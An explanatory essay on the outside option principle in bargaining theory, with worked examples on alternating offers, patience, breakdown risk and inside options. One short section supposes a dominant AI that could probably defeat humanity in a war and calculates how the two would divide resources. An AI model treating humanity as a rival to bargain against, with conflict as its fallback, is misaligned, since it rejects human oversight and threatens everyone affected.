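# The outside option principle and what a weaker party can claim in bargaining

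## What an outside option is and why it may not help

The outside option principle is a result in bargaining theory, the part of game theory that studies how parties divide something they can have only if they agree. Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked, John Sutton and others worked it out in the 1980s. An outside option is what a party gets if it ends the bargaining for good and takes its best alternative, such as another buyer, another job or a war. According to the principle, an outside option changes the deal only if it is worth more than the share its owner would get without it.

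### Fifty or sixty-five

Suppose Ruth and Karl can share 100 if they agree on how to divide it. They are equally patient and equally good at haggling. Ruth can walk away and collect 30 from somebody else, but Karl gets nothing if they don't agree. How much of the 100 should Ruth expect?

A natural answer is that Ruth gets 65. She can get 30 without Karl, a deal with him adds 70, and two equally good hagglers should halve the 70. Economists call this rule split-the-difference, and it gives each side its fallback plus half of what remains.

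The other answer is that Ruth gets 50. She would get half if she had no alternative, and she still prefers 50 to the 30 her alternative is worth, so Karl can offer 50 and ignore any talk of leaving. Under this rule, called deal-me-out, the two sides split the total equally unless one side's alternative is worth more than half. In that case, that side gets exactly what its alternative is worth and the other side gets the rest.

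| Ruth's outside option | Ruth's share under split-the-difference | Ruth's share under deal-me-out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 55 | 50 |
| 30 | 65 | 50 |
| 50 | 75 | 50 |
| 60 | 80 | 60 |
| 80 | 90 | 80 |

Ruth's share rises by half a unit for each extra unit of her fallback under split-the-difference. Under deal-me-out, her share stays the same until her fallback exceeds fifty units, then rises by a full unit for each extra unit. The two rules differ most when her fallback is worth exactly half the total.

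The outside option principle supports deal-me-out, at least for bargainers as evenly matched as these two. Explaining why requires a few ideas about how people bargain.

### Offers, delay and empty threats

In economics, the surplus is what the parties can share if they agree. Muthoo (2000) gives the example of a house sale in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*. Aruna will sell for anything above £50,000 and Mohan will pay up to £70,000, so they are bargaining over £20,000. If they are equally impatient, they will probably agree on £60,000.

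The usual explanation for why the two sides settle, when each could go on demanding nearly everything, is that both lose something by delaying. In the standard model they make alternating offers: one proposes, and the other accepts or refuses and then makes the next proposal. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, compare this to haggling in street markets and bazaars. Nobody has to stand by an earlier offer, and no rule limits how long the haggling can last. But every refusal delays agreement by at least a round, and a payoff one round away is worth less than the same payoff now. The discount factor, δ, measures how much less. With δ = 0.9, a promise of 50 in the next round is worth 45 now. A more patient party has a higher δ.

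*ECO2030*, a set of lecture slides by Osborne (2018), works through a two-round version that shows how delay turns into bargaining power. Karl proposes first. Ruth may refuse and make one proposal of her own, and if Karl refuses that, both get nothing. Ruth's outside option is set aside for now. Solving the game starts with the second round, where Ruth can ask for all 100 because Karl gains nothing by refusing. In the first round, she therefore compares Karl's offer with 100 one round later, which at δ = 0.9 is worth 90 to her now. She accepts 90 or more and refuses anything less. Karl can work this out too, so he offers 90 and keeps 10. If Ruth were much less patient, with δ = 0.6, he would offer only 60.

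The result is lopsided because Ruth makes the final offer. If there is no final round and offers can go back and forth indefinitely, two equally patient bargainers reach a nearly even split. With δ = 0.9 for both, the first proposer gets about 52.6 and the other about 47.4, and the gap shrinks towards zero as the time between offers gets shorter.

Solving from the end also rules out bluffs. Suppose Karl announces at the start that he will never take less than 60. If Ruth believed him, her best reply would be to give in, and a deal at 60 would be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither of them could gain by changing strategy alone. The same is true of 70 or 95, so Nash equilibrium alone predicts almost nothing about bargaining. Game theorists therefore also require threats to be credible, meaning that carrying them out would be in the threatener's interest when the moment came. A set of strategies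 in which every threat is credible is called a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Karl's threat is not credible, because he would do better to accept a firm offer of 55 now than to hold out for 60 next round, which is worth only 54 today.

Ruth's threat to leave for 30 fails in the same way, because if Karl holds firm at 50, she would rather stay. Muthoo applies the same point to the house sale. If a second buyer makes Aruna a fixed offer below £60,000, Mohan can still pay £60,000. Even an offer of £59,000 doesn't help her, though under split-the-difference it would have raised the price to £64,500. If the second buyer offers more than £60,000, Aruna's threat to sell elsewhere is credible, and Mohan has to match the offer or at most add a penny. Muthoo's other example of a threat that isn't credible is an employee who earns £65,001 and demands a rise because of a job offer at £65,000.

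### How the right to leave entered the theory

Split-the-difference is not a silly rule. It follows from a respectable theory, applied in a way that looks harmless.

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) assumed two highly rational people with equal bargaining skill and full knowledge of each other's preferences. Without modelling their offers, he set out a few conditions that a sensible agreement ought to meet and proved that only one agreement meets them. This agreement, the Nash bargaining solution, maximises the product of the two parties' gains over a stated disagreement point. If Ruth and Karl both get zero when they disagree, an equal split gives the highest product, 50 × 50 = 2,500, while a 60–40 split gives 2,400. If Ruth's disagreement payoff is 30 instead, the product is highest when she gets 65, which gives each of them a gain of 35 and a product of 1,225. An equal split would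 give only 20 × 50 = 1,000. Split-the-difference is therefore the Nash solution with the outside option used as the disagreement point.

But the outside option may not belong in the disagreement point. Nash described that point only as "the anticipation of no cooperation between the bargainers" and set it at zero. He did not specify whether no cooperation means that the two haggle forever or that one of them gives up and goes elsewhere. The difference matters to Ruth because she doesn't receive the 30 while she haggles with Karl. She gets it only by giving up whatever Karl would have paid her, so having it available doesn't make waiting any easier.

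Brekke, Ciccone and colleagues illustrate the distinction in *Reference points in sequential bargaining* with two people bargaining over 80. If each of them collects 20 when they fail to agree, only 40 is at stake. If the 20 is instead an outside option, as their model defines it, the person who takes it gets 20, the other gets nothing, and the remaining 60 is lost.

One of Nash's own conditions suggests that it is better to treat Ruth's 30 as a limit on the possible agreements than as the disagreement point. He required that if a pair would choose a certain agreement from a list, they should still choose it when other agreements are removed. Ruth's alternative removes every deal that pays her less than 30. The equal split remains, so it should still be the outcome. If her alternative were worth 60, it would remove the equal split too, and the remaining deal with the highest product of payoffs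 would be 60–40. This rule is called deal-me-out, and it follows from Nash's theory with the disagreement point left at zero.

Only the models with explicit offers showed which reading fits which situation. Ingolf Ståhl studied alternating offers in the late 1960s and the 1970s, mostly with a fixed last round. Ariel Rubinstein removed the last round in 1982 and proved that, under fairly mild assumptions about impatience, the game has a single subgame-perfect equilibrium, with agreement in the first round. Neither player in Rubinstein's game could go elsewhere. In 1984 Shaked and Sutton let an employer switch from one worker to another, so the employer's alternative was itself another round of bargaining. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) then connected the two traditions by showing that the outcome of alternating offers approaches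 the Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes small, provided the modeller picks a disagreement point that suits whatever is pushing the parties to settle.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) objected in *An Outside Option Experiment* that economists had often "naively" treated outside options as disagreement payoffs. The survey by Binmore and colleagues from the same year describes this practice as commonplace in models of wage negotiation. In Binmore, Shaked and Sutton's own analysis, an outside option affects the bargain only if a bargainer would otherwise leave to take it. Their laboratory subjects came closer to that prediction than to the conventional one.

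### The principle, and what it means for the weaker side

Abreu and Manea (2025) state the principle in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*. In Rubinstein-style bargaining, an outside option changes the usual division only if it is binding, meaning that it is worth more than the share its owner would get if nobody could leave. If the option raises its owner's payoff, the new payoff exactly equals the option's value. If both sides had binding options, there would be no deal, because the two options together would be worth more than the surplus.

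The outside option principle can both help and hurt a party with poor alternatives. It can help because a terrible fallback need not lower that party's share. In Muthoo's example, Jake steals a million dollars and a corrupt policeman catches him. If the policeman reports him, Jake loses the money and faces a fine or prison, and the policeman gets nothing. By the principle, the bribe is half a million however harsh the sentence, not the nearly full million one might expect, because the policeman would rather take half a million than report Jake and get nothing. Jake's dread of prison would matter only if the threat to report him were credible.

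The policeman's lack of a good alternative protects Jake. If the police force paid a reward of 700,000 for turning in a thief, reporting Jake would be worth more to the policeman than taking half the money, so he could insist on 700,000 and Jake would keep 300,000. The length of Jake's prison sentence would still not affect the split. When the stronger side's fallback is worth more than the share it would otherwise get, the weaker side gets what remains after matching that fallback.

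A modest improvement in the weaker party's outside option need not raise its share. Aruna gains nothing when her rival offer rises from £52,000 to £59,000. Yet policies to help people who get poor deals often try to give them better alternatives. Muthoo reports that job programmes for married women in poor countries have had some success in raising their share within the household, and partly credits the better life these women could now have after a divorce. That explanation works only if divorce has become better than the marriage as it stood, because otherwise a woman still can't credibly threaten to leave. Even if she can't, the programme may have helped her, since her wages add to what the couple has to share.

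It is unclear how far the principle can be trusted. In their survey, Binmore and colleagues warned that apparently minor changes in the rules of the game can change the result. They also called it worrying that a model by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, though not strictly comparable, led to strikingly different conclusions about outside options.

### Humans and a dominant AI

Now suppose the weaker party is humanity and the stronger one is a dominant AI, meaning an AI system, or a group of them acting together, that would probably win a conflict with humanity. Each side can try to reach terms, fight, or leave and do without the other. Under the outside option principle, humans can claim a substantial share even if they would probably lose a war, as long as fighting is not worth too much to the AI. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI would win with probability 0.9 and that the war would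 destroy 30 of the 100 at stake. Fighting is then worth 0.9 × 70 = 63 to the AI and 7 to humans. Since 63 is more than half of the 100, the AI gets 63 and humans get the remaining 37. Split-the-difference would have given humans 22. If the war would destroy 50, fighting would be worth only 45 to the AI, and the two sides would get equal shares. An equal division may well look too generous to the side that would probably lose a war. The result assumes, among other things, that the two sides are equally patient and that the AI cannot name its terms and refuse to hear a counteroffer.

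To work out what a weaker party can claim, in this case or a more ordinary one, the reader has to answer these questions:

1. What is the surplus, and how would the two sides divide it if neither could leave? Patience matters here, and an equal split is only the simplest case.
2. What would each side get by leaving for good, and is that more than its share in the first answer?
3. Is the alternative really an outside option? Income that arrives while the talks drag on works differently, and so does a payoff that follows an accidental collapse of the talks.
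4. Who can walk away, and at what moment? It makes a difference whether the other side has a last chance to improve its offer.
5. Is the value of the alternative fixed and known to both sides, or does it depend on a further bargain with somebody else, or on facts that one side can hide?
6. Can either side tie its own hands before the bargaining starts, and can each rely on the other to keep the deal afterwards?
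7. Do real bargainers behave as the model predicts?
8. If the stronger side's alternative is to fight or to separate, what would doing so cost it?

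## Working out the split and testing whether an outside option changes it

Whether Ruth's outside option matters depends on what she would get without it. The alternating-offers model gives her exact share in that case, and a short proof shows that no other share is possible. The proof needs only one more comparison to cover outside options.

### The split when nobody can leave

Ruth and Karl bargain over a surplus of 1 and have the same discount factor δ. Karl makes the first offer, and both get zero if they never agree. Rubinstein first proved that this game has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982). The proof below comes from Shaked and Sutton's *Involuntary Unemployment as a Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1984). Binmore and colleagues consider this proof especially useful because it is easy to adapt when the rules change.

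The game has no last round, so nobody can solve it by working backwards from the end. Shaked and Sutton instead allow for many equilibria and work out how far apart the proposer's payoffs in them could be. Let M be the most that a proposer gets in any equilibrium, and m the least (strictly, the limits of these payoffs). Ruth and Karl are equally patient, and the game ahead looks the same whenever someone is about to propose, so M and m are the same for both of them and in every round.

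Suppose Karl has made Ruth an offer. If she refuses, she will propose in the next round and get between m and M, so refusing is worth between δm and δM to her now.

This limits what Karl can get. Ruth will accept anything above δM, because refusing can't bring her more than that. So Karl can count on keeping at least 1 − δM, which means that

m ≥ 1 − δM.

Ruth will also turn down anything below δm, because refusing is worth at least that much. So Karl can't get more than 1 − δm from an agreement today, which suggests that

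M ≤ 1 − δm.

Karl can't get a proposer's best payoff, M, by deliberately making an offer Ruth will refuse and waiting for something better, as Xu (2024) shows in *ECON 6110, Microeconomic Theory III Section 7*. After Ruth's refusal, Karl would be the responder, and the most a responder can get is δM. One round earlier, that is worth δ²M, which is less than M, so the upper limit stands.

Subtracting the lower limit from the upper one gives

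M − m ≤ δ(M − m).

The difference M − m can't be negative, and δ is less than 1, so the difference must be zero. Every equilibrium pays the proposer the same amount, and that amount satisfies M = 1 − δM. Hence

- the proposer gets 1/(1 + δ), and
- the responder gets δ/(1 + δ).

The split can be found by repeatedly narrowing the limits on what a proposer can get. With a surplus of 100 and δ = 0.9, a proposer can't get more than 100. Refusing is then worth at most 90, so a proposer can count on at least 10. But if a proposer always gets at least 10, refusing is worth at least 9, and nobody can get more than 91 by proposing. That makes refusing worth at most 81.9, which raises the proposer's minimum to 18.1. The next pass gives a range of 24.7 to 83.7. Each pass makes the range 19 per cent narrower, and it converges on 52.6.

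The argument so far rules out every payoff but one, but it doesn't show that an equilibrium with that payoff exists. Osborne shows this by checking a pair of strategies in which each player always offers the other 47.4 and accepts any offer of at least 47.4. Karl gains nothing by offering more. If he offers less, Ruth refuses and he gets 47.4 a round later, which is worth 42.6 now, instead of the 52.6 he could have had. Ruth gains nothing by refusing 47.4, because the 52.6 she would get next round is worth 47.4 today. Checking one departure at a time isn't enough in every endless game, but Osborne shows that it is enough here because haggling forever is the worst outcome for both players.

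Ruth accepts Karl's first offer, but he offers her 47.4 only because she could refuse and make a counter-offer, and he knows what that would be worth to her.

Karl's lead of 5.3 shrinks as the time between offers gets shorter. At δ = 0.99 he gets 50.3 and Ruth gets 49.7. The limit, an equal split, is the sensible case for most purposes, since people talking to each other can usually reply within minutes.

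The single answer depends partly on the assumption that a proposer can always improve an offer by a tiny amount. Binmore and colleagues point out that any division can be an equilibrium if two people must divide a dollar in whole cents and δ is above 0.99. Waiting a round then costs less than a cent, so a responder who expects 60 cents next round would refuse 59 now. They judge that in most applications a round costs enough, relative to the smallest coin, for the single answer to hold. Osborne notes that the game also has an equilibrium for every possible division when three or more parties must all agree.

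### How patience changes the split

When Ruth and Karl differ in patience, the same proof works with separate limits for each of them. Ray, in *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements*, carries it through. If Karl's discount factor is δ1 and Ruth's is δ2, Karl gets

(1 − δ2)/(1 − δ1δ2)

when he proposes first, and Ruth gets the rest. With δ1 = 0.9 and δ2 = 0.8, Karl gets 71.4 out of 100. If Ruth proposes first, he still gets 64.3. A seemingly small difference in patience is worth far more to him than the first move.

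The formula becomes simpler when offers come quickly. It then helps to describe impatience by a discount rate, meaning the proportion of value that a payoff loses per unit of time, such as 5 per cent a year. Write r1 and r2 for the two rates. Over a short round of length t, a payoff loses about r1t of its value for Karl and r2t for Ruth, so 1 − δ2 is roughly r2t and 1 − δ1δ2 is roughly (r1 + r2)t. The t cancels, and as the rounds get shorter

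- Karl's share approaches r2/(r1 + r2), and
- Ruth's share approaches r1/(r1 + r2).

Each side's share is proportional to the other side's impatience. If Karl discounts at 5 per cent a year and Ruth at 10 per cent, Karl gets two thirds. He would also get two thirds if the rates were 0.05 and 0.1 per cent, because only the ratio matters. A difference in patience can therefore be decisive even when a day's delay barely reduces what the surplus is worth to either of them. Osborne adds that if one player's discount factor approaches 1 while the other's stays fixed, the patient player's share approaches the whole surplus.

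Patience here includes anything that makes delay easier to bear. Muthoo mentions unions that build up a strike fund and firms that stockpile finished goods before wage talks, and adds that Margaret Thatcher got the British Coal Board to stockpile about a year's worth of coal before taking on the miners' union. People who are already badly off are at a disadvantage for the same reason. Someone who has been unemployed for a long time may accept almost any wage, and a poor country negotiating over trade is typically in more of a hurry than a rich one. A weaker party may therefore gain more from being able to wait than from having a second-rate alternative.

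The formula covers only losses from delay that are proportional to the payoff. Rubinstein also considered bargainers who lose a fixed amount each round. If Karl loses 1 per round and Ruth loses 2, Karl takes all 100 as the first proposer. If their losses are swapped, he keeps only 1. The result is so extreme because a fixed loss doesn't shrink with the share. Under discounting, someone who expects only 10 loses little by waiting for it, which keeps the less patient side from losing everything. If the two fixed losses are equal and small, Binmore and colleagues note, there are many equilibria, some with delays before agreement. For the rest of this section, each side's loss from delay is proportional to what it expects.

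### Letting the responder leave

Either party can now end the bargaining for good after refusing an offer, instead of waiting to make a counter-offer. If either does, both take their outside options, which are worth e1 to Karl and e2 to Ruth. For now, suppose the two options together are worth less than the surplus, so that some agreement is better for both than parting.

Let v1 and v2 be the acceptance values, the smallest shares that Karl and Ruth will take instead of refusing. When Ruth refuses an offer, she can do one of two things:

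- She can leave and collect e2.
- She can wait one round and make a counter-offer. Karl will then accept v1, so she keeps 1 − v1, which is worth δ(1 − v1) now.

She will choose whichever is better, and she won't accept less than that from Karl. The same goes for Karl when Ruth proposes. So the acceptance values satisfy

v1 = max{e1, δ(1 − v2)}

v2 = max{e2, δ(1 − v1)}.

The outside option principle depends on the "max". Ruth can't both leave and stay, so only the better of the two determines what she must be offered to agree.

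We solve the equations by trying each case and checking that it is consistent. If neither player does better by taking their outside option than by continuing to bargain, then v1 = v2 = δ/(1 + δ), as in the game without outside options. This case is consistent as long as e1 and e2 are both at most δ/(1 + δ).

Suppose instead that Ruth would rather leave and Karl would rather stay. Then v2 = e2 and v1 = δ(1 − e2). Leaving makes sense for Ruth only if e2 is at least δ(1 − v1), which equals δ − δ² + δ²e2. Collecting the terms in e2 gives e2(1 − δ²) ≥ δ(1 − δ), and dividing by 1 − δ² gives e2 ≥ δ/(1 + δ). The cut-off for Ruth's option is therefore the share she would get as a responder if nobody could leave. It takes this value because what she gets by staying depends on what Karl will accept, which in turn depends on what she will accept.

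If Karl is the one who would rather leave, the roles are reversed, with v1 = e1 and v2 = δ(1 − e1). Karl makes the first offer in every case and keeps 1 − v2. His share is therefore

- 1/(1 + δ) if neither option exceeds δ/(1 + δ),
- 1 − e2 if Ruth's option does, and
- 1 − δ(1 − e1) if his own does.

Binmore and colleagues give these values for the case where e1 + e2 is less than 2δ/(1 + δ), which prevents both options from binding at once. They credit the result to Binmore, Shaked and Sutton. Cunyat (1998), in *Strategic Negotiations and Outside Options*, gets the same three shares with a slightly different rule, under which if one party leaves, the other gets nothing. The difference in rules doesn't change the deal as long as the two options together are worth less than the surplus.

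The equations describe one equilibrium, and Shaked and Sutton's method shows that there are no others. Let Ruth's payoffs as a proposer lie between m2 and M2. If she refuses Karl's offer, staying is worth between δm2 and δM2, and leaving is worth e2. The value of refusing lies between max(e2, δm2) and max(e2, δM2). Replacing values below e2 with e2 can narrow this range but can't widen it. So the range of Karl's possible payoffs as a proposer is at most δ times as wide as Ruth's, and by the same reasoning hers is at most δ times as wide as his. Both ranges must therefore have zero width. The argument relies on the rule that nobody can leave after their own offer is refused, and without that rule there can be many equilibria.

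### An option of 0, 30 and 60

Let the surplus be 100 again, with δ = 0.9, and suppose that only Ruth has somewhere to go. Karl makes the first offer.

| Ruth's outside option | Value to her of refusing and staying | Smallest offer she accepts | Karl keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.4 | 47.4 | 52.6 |
| 30 | 47.4 | 47.4 | 52.6 |
| 60 | 57.6 | 60 | 40 |

An outside option of 30 doesn't change the split, because Ruth can stay and get 52.6 by proposing in the next round, which is worth 47.4 to her now. An option of 40 or 47 wouldn't change it either.

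With an option of 60, Ruth does better by leaving than by continuing to bargain, so Karl has to offer her 60. He doesn't need to offer more, because leaving would get her only 60 and staying to bargain is worth less. If she refuses and stays, she can make a counter-offer in the next round. Karl would then accept 36, because refusing would get him only 40 a round later. That leaves Ruth with 64 next round, which is worth 57.6 now.

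If Ruth speaks first, she gets 64. The extra 4 is the usual advantage of proposing first, and it shrinks as offers come faster. At δ = 0.99, she would get 60.4. With rapid offers, her share equals her option whoever goes first.

Sutton (1986), in *Non-Cooperative Bargaining Theory*, used this one-sided case to illustrate that explicit models of offers add to Nash's approach a cut-off that an outside option must exceed to change the split. The cut-off isn't always half. In an extreme example from Osborne, Karl makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Ruth would get nothing without an alternative, so any positive outside option binds and she gets exactly its value.

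Differences in patience also move the cut-off. Suppose offers are rapid and Ruth's discount rate is four times Karl's. Without exits, she would get 20 and Karl would get 80. An outside option of 30, which didn't help her when she was as patient as Karl, now raises her share from 20 to 30. Karl would need an option worth more than 80 to gain from it. A decent alternative therefore helps people most when their bargaining position is otherwise poor, as long as it is worth more than they would get without it.

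An option can also matter before it is available. Cunyat describes a result by Rubio for options whose value changes over time. If the option exceeds the cut-off in even one round when its owner could take it, the whole bargain can change. Say Ruth has nowhere to go today, but will be able to leave for 80 two rounds from now, when she next responds to an offer. Karl will then have to offer her 80, keeping 20 for himself. One round earlier, when Ruth proposes, he would accept 18 (0.9 times 20), so she could get 82. That is worth 73.8 to her today (0.9 times 82), so Karl has to offer her that much now. Testing only the option's present value would miss this effect.

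### When both sides have somewhere to go

If Ruth can leave for 60 and Karl for 50, they won't make a deal and shouldn't, because they have only 100 to share and get 110 in total by separating. Muthoo warns that a husband and wife who each try to get a better deal by making divorce more attractive to themselves may end up better off divorced.

When offers are rapid and there is a deal worth making, at most one of the two outside options can bind. The shares that Ruth and Karl would get without outside options add up to the whole surplus, however patient each of them is. If each had an option worth more than their own share, the two options would add up to more than the surplus, and there would be no deal.

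There is a small exception when offers are slow. At δ = 0.9, each side gets 47.4 as a responder, and twice that is only 94.7. If Ruth can leave for 50 and Karl for 48, both would rather leave than wait a round. Whoever proposes first offers the other the value of their option and keeps the rest, which is 2 more than the proposer's own option. So if Karl goes first they get 50 each, and if Ruth goes first she gets 52. At δ = 0.99, the options would have to add up to at least 99.5 for both to bind, and the exception disappears as offers get faster still.

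The weaker side's own alternative therefore usually doesn't determine what it gets. Suppose Ruth's option of 60 binds and offers are rapid. Karl gets 40 whether he has no alternative or one worth 10, 25 or 39. If his alternative rises to 41, he still doesn't get a better deal from Ruth, because the two of them then do better apart.

A fall in Ruth's option can raise Karl's share. If her option drops from 60 to 55, she gets 55 and Karl gets 45. He gains one unit for every unit she loses until her option falls to 50. Below that, it no longer binds, and they share equally. Karl therefore has more reason to care about Ruth's option than about his own. Being more patient wouldn't help him either, because Ruth could still leave for 60 and he would still have to match it.

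### The procedure

When offers are quick and the outside options are fixed and known to both sides, the whole calculation comes down to this:

1. Measure the surplus and both outside options on the same scale, starting from the same zero.
2. Add up the outside options. If they come to more than the surplus, there is no deal.
3. Work out each side's share if nobody could leave. It is half each if they are equally patient. Otherwise each side's share is the other's discount rate divided by the sum of the two rates.
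4. Compare each side's outside option with that side's share.
5. If neither option is larger, ignore them both. If one is larger, its owner gets exactly the value of the option, and the other side gets the rest.

Muthoo (2009), in *Outside Options*, gives the example of a university bargaining over pay with an economist who has a fixed offer from a similar university. It is unclear whether her pay will equal or exceed that offer. Suppose, with invented figures, that her work is worth 100,000 a year to the university, that it has no other candidate, and that she would earn nothing without a job. If both sides are equally patient, she would get 50,000 without the rival offer. An offer of 40,000 would not change that, but an offer of 70,000 would raise her pay to exactly 70,000. If her discount rate were twice the university's, she would get only 33,333 without a rival offer, so an offer of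 40,000 would raise her pay to 40,000.

If the university has another candidate who would leave it 70,000 better off than an empty post, and the two sides are again equally patient, the economist gets 30,000, because the university's option is worth more than its half. A rival offer of 20,000 or even 29,000 doesn't help her. With an offer of 40,000 she takes the other job, since 40,000 and 70,000 add up to more than 100,000.

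If Ruth's option of 60 binds, she gets 60 and Karl gets 40. The most common mistake is to add half of what remains to the option, as split-the-difference does, which would give Ruth 80 and Karl 20. But if Karl offers her 61, she can't do better by leaving, which gives her 60, or by waiting, which at δ = 0.9 is worth 57.6 now, so she can't credibly hold out for 80. Adding half would be right if Ruth got the 60 when some random event ended the talks, but here, as Muthoo stresses, the talks end only if somebody decides to leave.

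## Telling apart the costs of waiting, breakdown and leaving

The example of Ruth's 60 suggests that a fallback's effect depends on both its size and what would bring it about.

The two reasons to settle that Binmore and colleagues considered in 1986 were impatience and the fear that talks will collapse. The 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues lists three ways in which two parties can fail to agree:

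- Impasse: they refuse each other's offers forever.
- Breakdown: an outside event ends the talks against both sides' wishes.
- Exit: one party decides to give up, and both take their best alternatives.

The outside option principle applies only to what a party would get by leaving. The parties divide their gains starting from what they would receive in an impasse or a breakdown, so even a small payoff in either case changes the deal. Terms vary between authors, and Binmore and Eguia (2017), in *Bargaining with Outside Options*, use "breakdown" for a deliberate exit.

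### When an accident can end the talks

Suppose Ruth and Karl don't mind waiting, but every refusal carries some risk that the talks will collapse. Muthoo (1999), in *Risk of Breakdown*, gives the example of two firms haggling over the returns from a new technology when an outsider invents a better one. He also counts it as a breakdown when a negotiator gets fed up and storms out, because nobody can predict when that will happen.

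Let δ now be the probability that the talks survive a refusal. If they collapse, Karl gets a and Ruth gets b, which together are less than the surplus of 1. As before, v1 and v2 are the smallest shares that Karl and Ruth will accept. If Ruth refuses an offer and the talks survive, she can propose a deal that leaves Karl v1 and keep the rest. The same reasoning applies to Karl, so

v2 = δ(1 − v1) + (1 − δ)b

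v1 = δ(1 − v2) + (1 − δ)a.

With an outside option, Ruth took the better of two payoffs and the other dropped out of the calculation. Here chance decides which one she gets, so she has to average them, and any increase in b makes refusing more attractive. Substituting the second equation into the first and collecting the terms in v2 gives

(1 − δ²)v2 = δ(1 − δ)(1 − a) + (1 − δ)b.

Dividing by 1 − δ² gives the responder's share:

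v2 = (δ(1 − a) + b)/(1 + δ).

As the risk of breakdown after each refusal shrinks, δ approaches 1 and Ruth's share approaches b + (1 − a − b)/2, which is the split-the-difference result. Osborne reaches the same limit. If the surplus is 100 and breakdown would give Ruth 30 and Karl nothing, Ruth gets 63.2 when the risk is 10 per cent, 64.8 when it is 1 per cent, and 65 in the limit.

A 1 per cent chance of receiving 30 can raise Ruth's share by about 15 because Karl faces the same risk and has more to lose. At an even split, Ruth would lose 20 if the talks collapsed and Karl would lose 50, so Karl would be keener to settle and Ruth could hold out for more. The pressure is equal only when both would lose the same amount, which happens when Ruth gets 65 and Karl gets 35. The size of the risk cancels out, much as the length of a round did when only patience mattered.

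Muthoo applies the idea to Aruna's house. Suppose the housing market might pick up while she and Mohan haggle. Their talks would then break down, and she would sell to someone else at a profit of £3,000 while he gained £7,000 by buying a different house. They have £20,000 to share now, so a deal is worth only £10,000 more to them than a breakdown. If they split that equally, Aruna makes £8,000 and the price is £58,000. If her breakdown profit were £8,000 instead, the price would be £60,500. If these profits were outside options, the price would be £60,000 in both cases, because none of them exceeds the £10,000 that each side would get from an equal split of the £20,000.

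The risk that talks break down by accident is especially dangerous for a party with a terrible fallback. Jake's bribe was half a million however long his prison sentence, because the corrupt policeman would never choose to report him. But Muthoo also considers the risk that an honest policeman turns up during the haggling and reports Jake. Suppose the punishment is as bad for Jake as losing 600,000 on top of the stolen million, and the corrupt policeman would get nothing. Settling then leaves the two of them 1.6 million better off in total than if Jake is reported. Each gains 800,000, so the bribe is 800,000 and Jake keeps only 200,000. A longer sentence would now raise the bribe. By the same logic, the risk of an accidental war can weaken a party that could safely ignore a threat of deliberate war.

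According to Muthoo, the more risk-averse side gets less of the gain because it is more anxious to avoid a breakdown. Suppose both sides would get nothing in a breakdown, Karl is neutral about risk, and Ruth's utility is the square root of her share. She would then be indifferent between a certain 25 and an even chance of 100 or nothing. As the risk of breakdown shrinks, the outcome approaches the Nash solution, which here maximises √x × (100 − x), where x is Ruth's share. The maximum is at 33.3, so her risk aversion reduces her share by a third from the 50 she would otherwise get.

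### When delay and accidents both matter

In most real talks, delay is costly and there is also some risk of collapse. The survey by Binmore and colleagues gives a disagreement point for this case. Let λ be the rate at which breakdowns occur, such as 10 per cent a year, and let r be a party's discount rate. A party with breakdown payoff b then has the disagreement payoff

q = λb/(λ + r).

A party's q is the present value of what it could expect if both sides refused every offer until an accident ended the talks. A breakdown that is probably far off counts for less, especially to an impatient party. Each party gets its own q plus a share of what remains, in proportion to 1/(λ + r), where r is that party's discount rate.

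Suppose Ruth and Karl both discount at 10 per cent a year, and only Ruth has a breakdown payoff, worth 30. If the breakdown rate is also 10 per cent, her q is 15. She gets that plus half of the remaining 85, or 57.5. With a breakdown rate of 2 per cent she would get 52.5, and with 50 per cent she would get 62.5. Her share moves from an even split towards split-the-difference as the breakdown rate rises relative to the discount rate.

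The risk of breakdown also changes how much patience matters. If Ruth discounts at 10 per cent and Karl at 5, she gets 33.3 when there is no such risk. A breakdown rate of 10 per cent raises her share to 42.9 even if she would get nothing in a breakdown, because Karl now has a reason to hurry too. If she would get 30 in a breakdown, her share is 51.4.

Outside options enter the analysis only after this calculation. In the last example, being able to leave for a job or buyer worth 50 would not improve Ruth's deal, even though 50 is far more than the 33.3 she would get without the risk.

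### What each side receives during a deadlock

Often at least one side receives something while the two haggle, though Ruth and Karl so far have not. Muthoo (1999), in *Inside Options*, considers a seller who enjoys her house until she sells it. If living there is worth g a year to her and she discounts at rate r, living there forever is worth g/r. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a benefit of £2,500 a year is worth £50,000.

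This conversion puts an impasse payoff on the same scale as the surplus. If an endless deadlock would be worth c to Ruth, she receives (1 − δ)c during a single round, where δ is her discount factor. Refusing an offer is therefore worth (1 − δ)c + δ(1 − v1) to her, which is the breakdown equation with c in place of b. Equally patient bargainers who make rapid offers will each get their impasse payoff plus half of the remaining surplus.

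The sale price therefore depends on where Aruna's £50,000 minimum comes from. If it is the value of living in the house, she already enjoys it during the talks, so she and Mohan split only the remaining £20,000 equally and the price is £60,000. If instead the house stands empty and is useless to her, and the £50,000 is a fixed offer from another buyer, they are bargaining over the full £70,000. Half of that is £35,000, which is less than the rival offer, so Mohan has to pay exactly £50,000.

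The effect can be large when one side already holds most of the prize. Suppose an endless deadlock would be worth 70 to Karl and 10 to Ruth, and would waste the other 20. With equal patience, they split the 20 evenly, so Karl gets 80 and Ruth gets 20, even if Karl has no outside option. An even split of the whole 100 would leave him worse off than never agreeing.

If Ruth were twice as impatient as Karl, she would get 16.7 instead of 20. If neither side received anything during the talks, the same difference in patience would lower her share from 50 to 33.3. Her loss is smaller here because impatience affects only the division of what an agreement adds, and this agreement adds little.

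The impasse payoffs also change how much an outside option must be worth to affect the outcome. With equal patience, Ruth now gains from any option worth more than 20, so one worth 25 raises her share to 25. Karl gains only from an option worth more than 80. An option worth 75 would have got him 75 if nobody received anything during the talks, but now it makes no difference.

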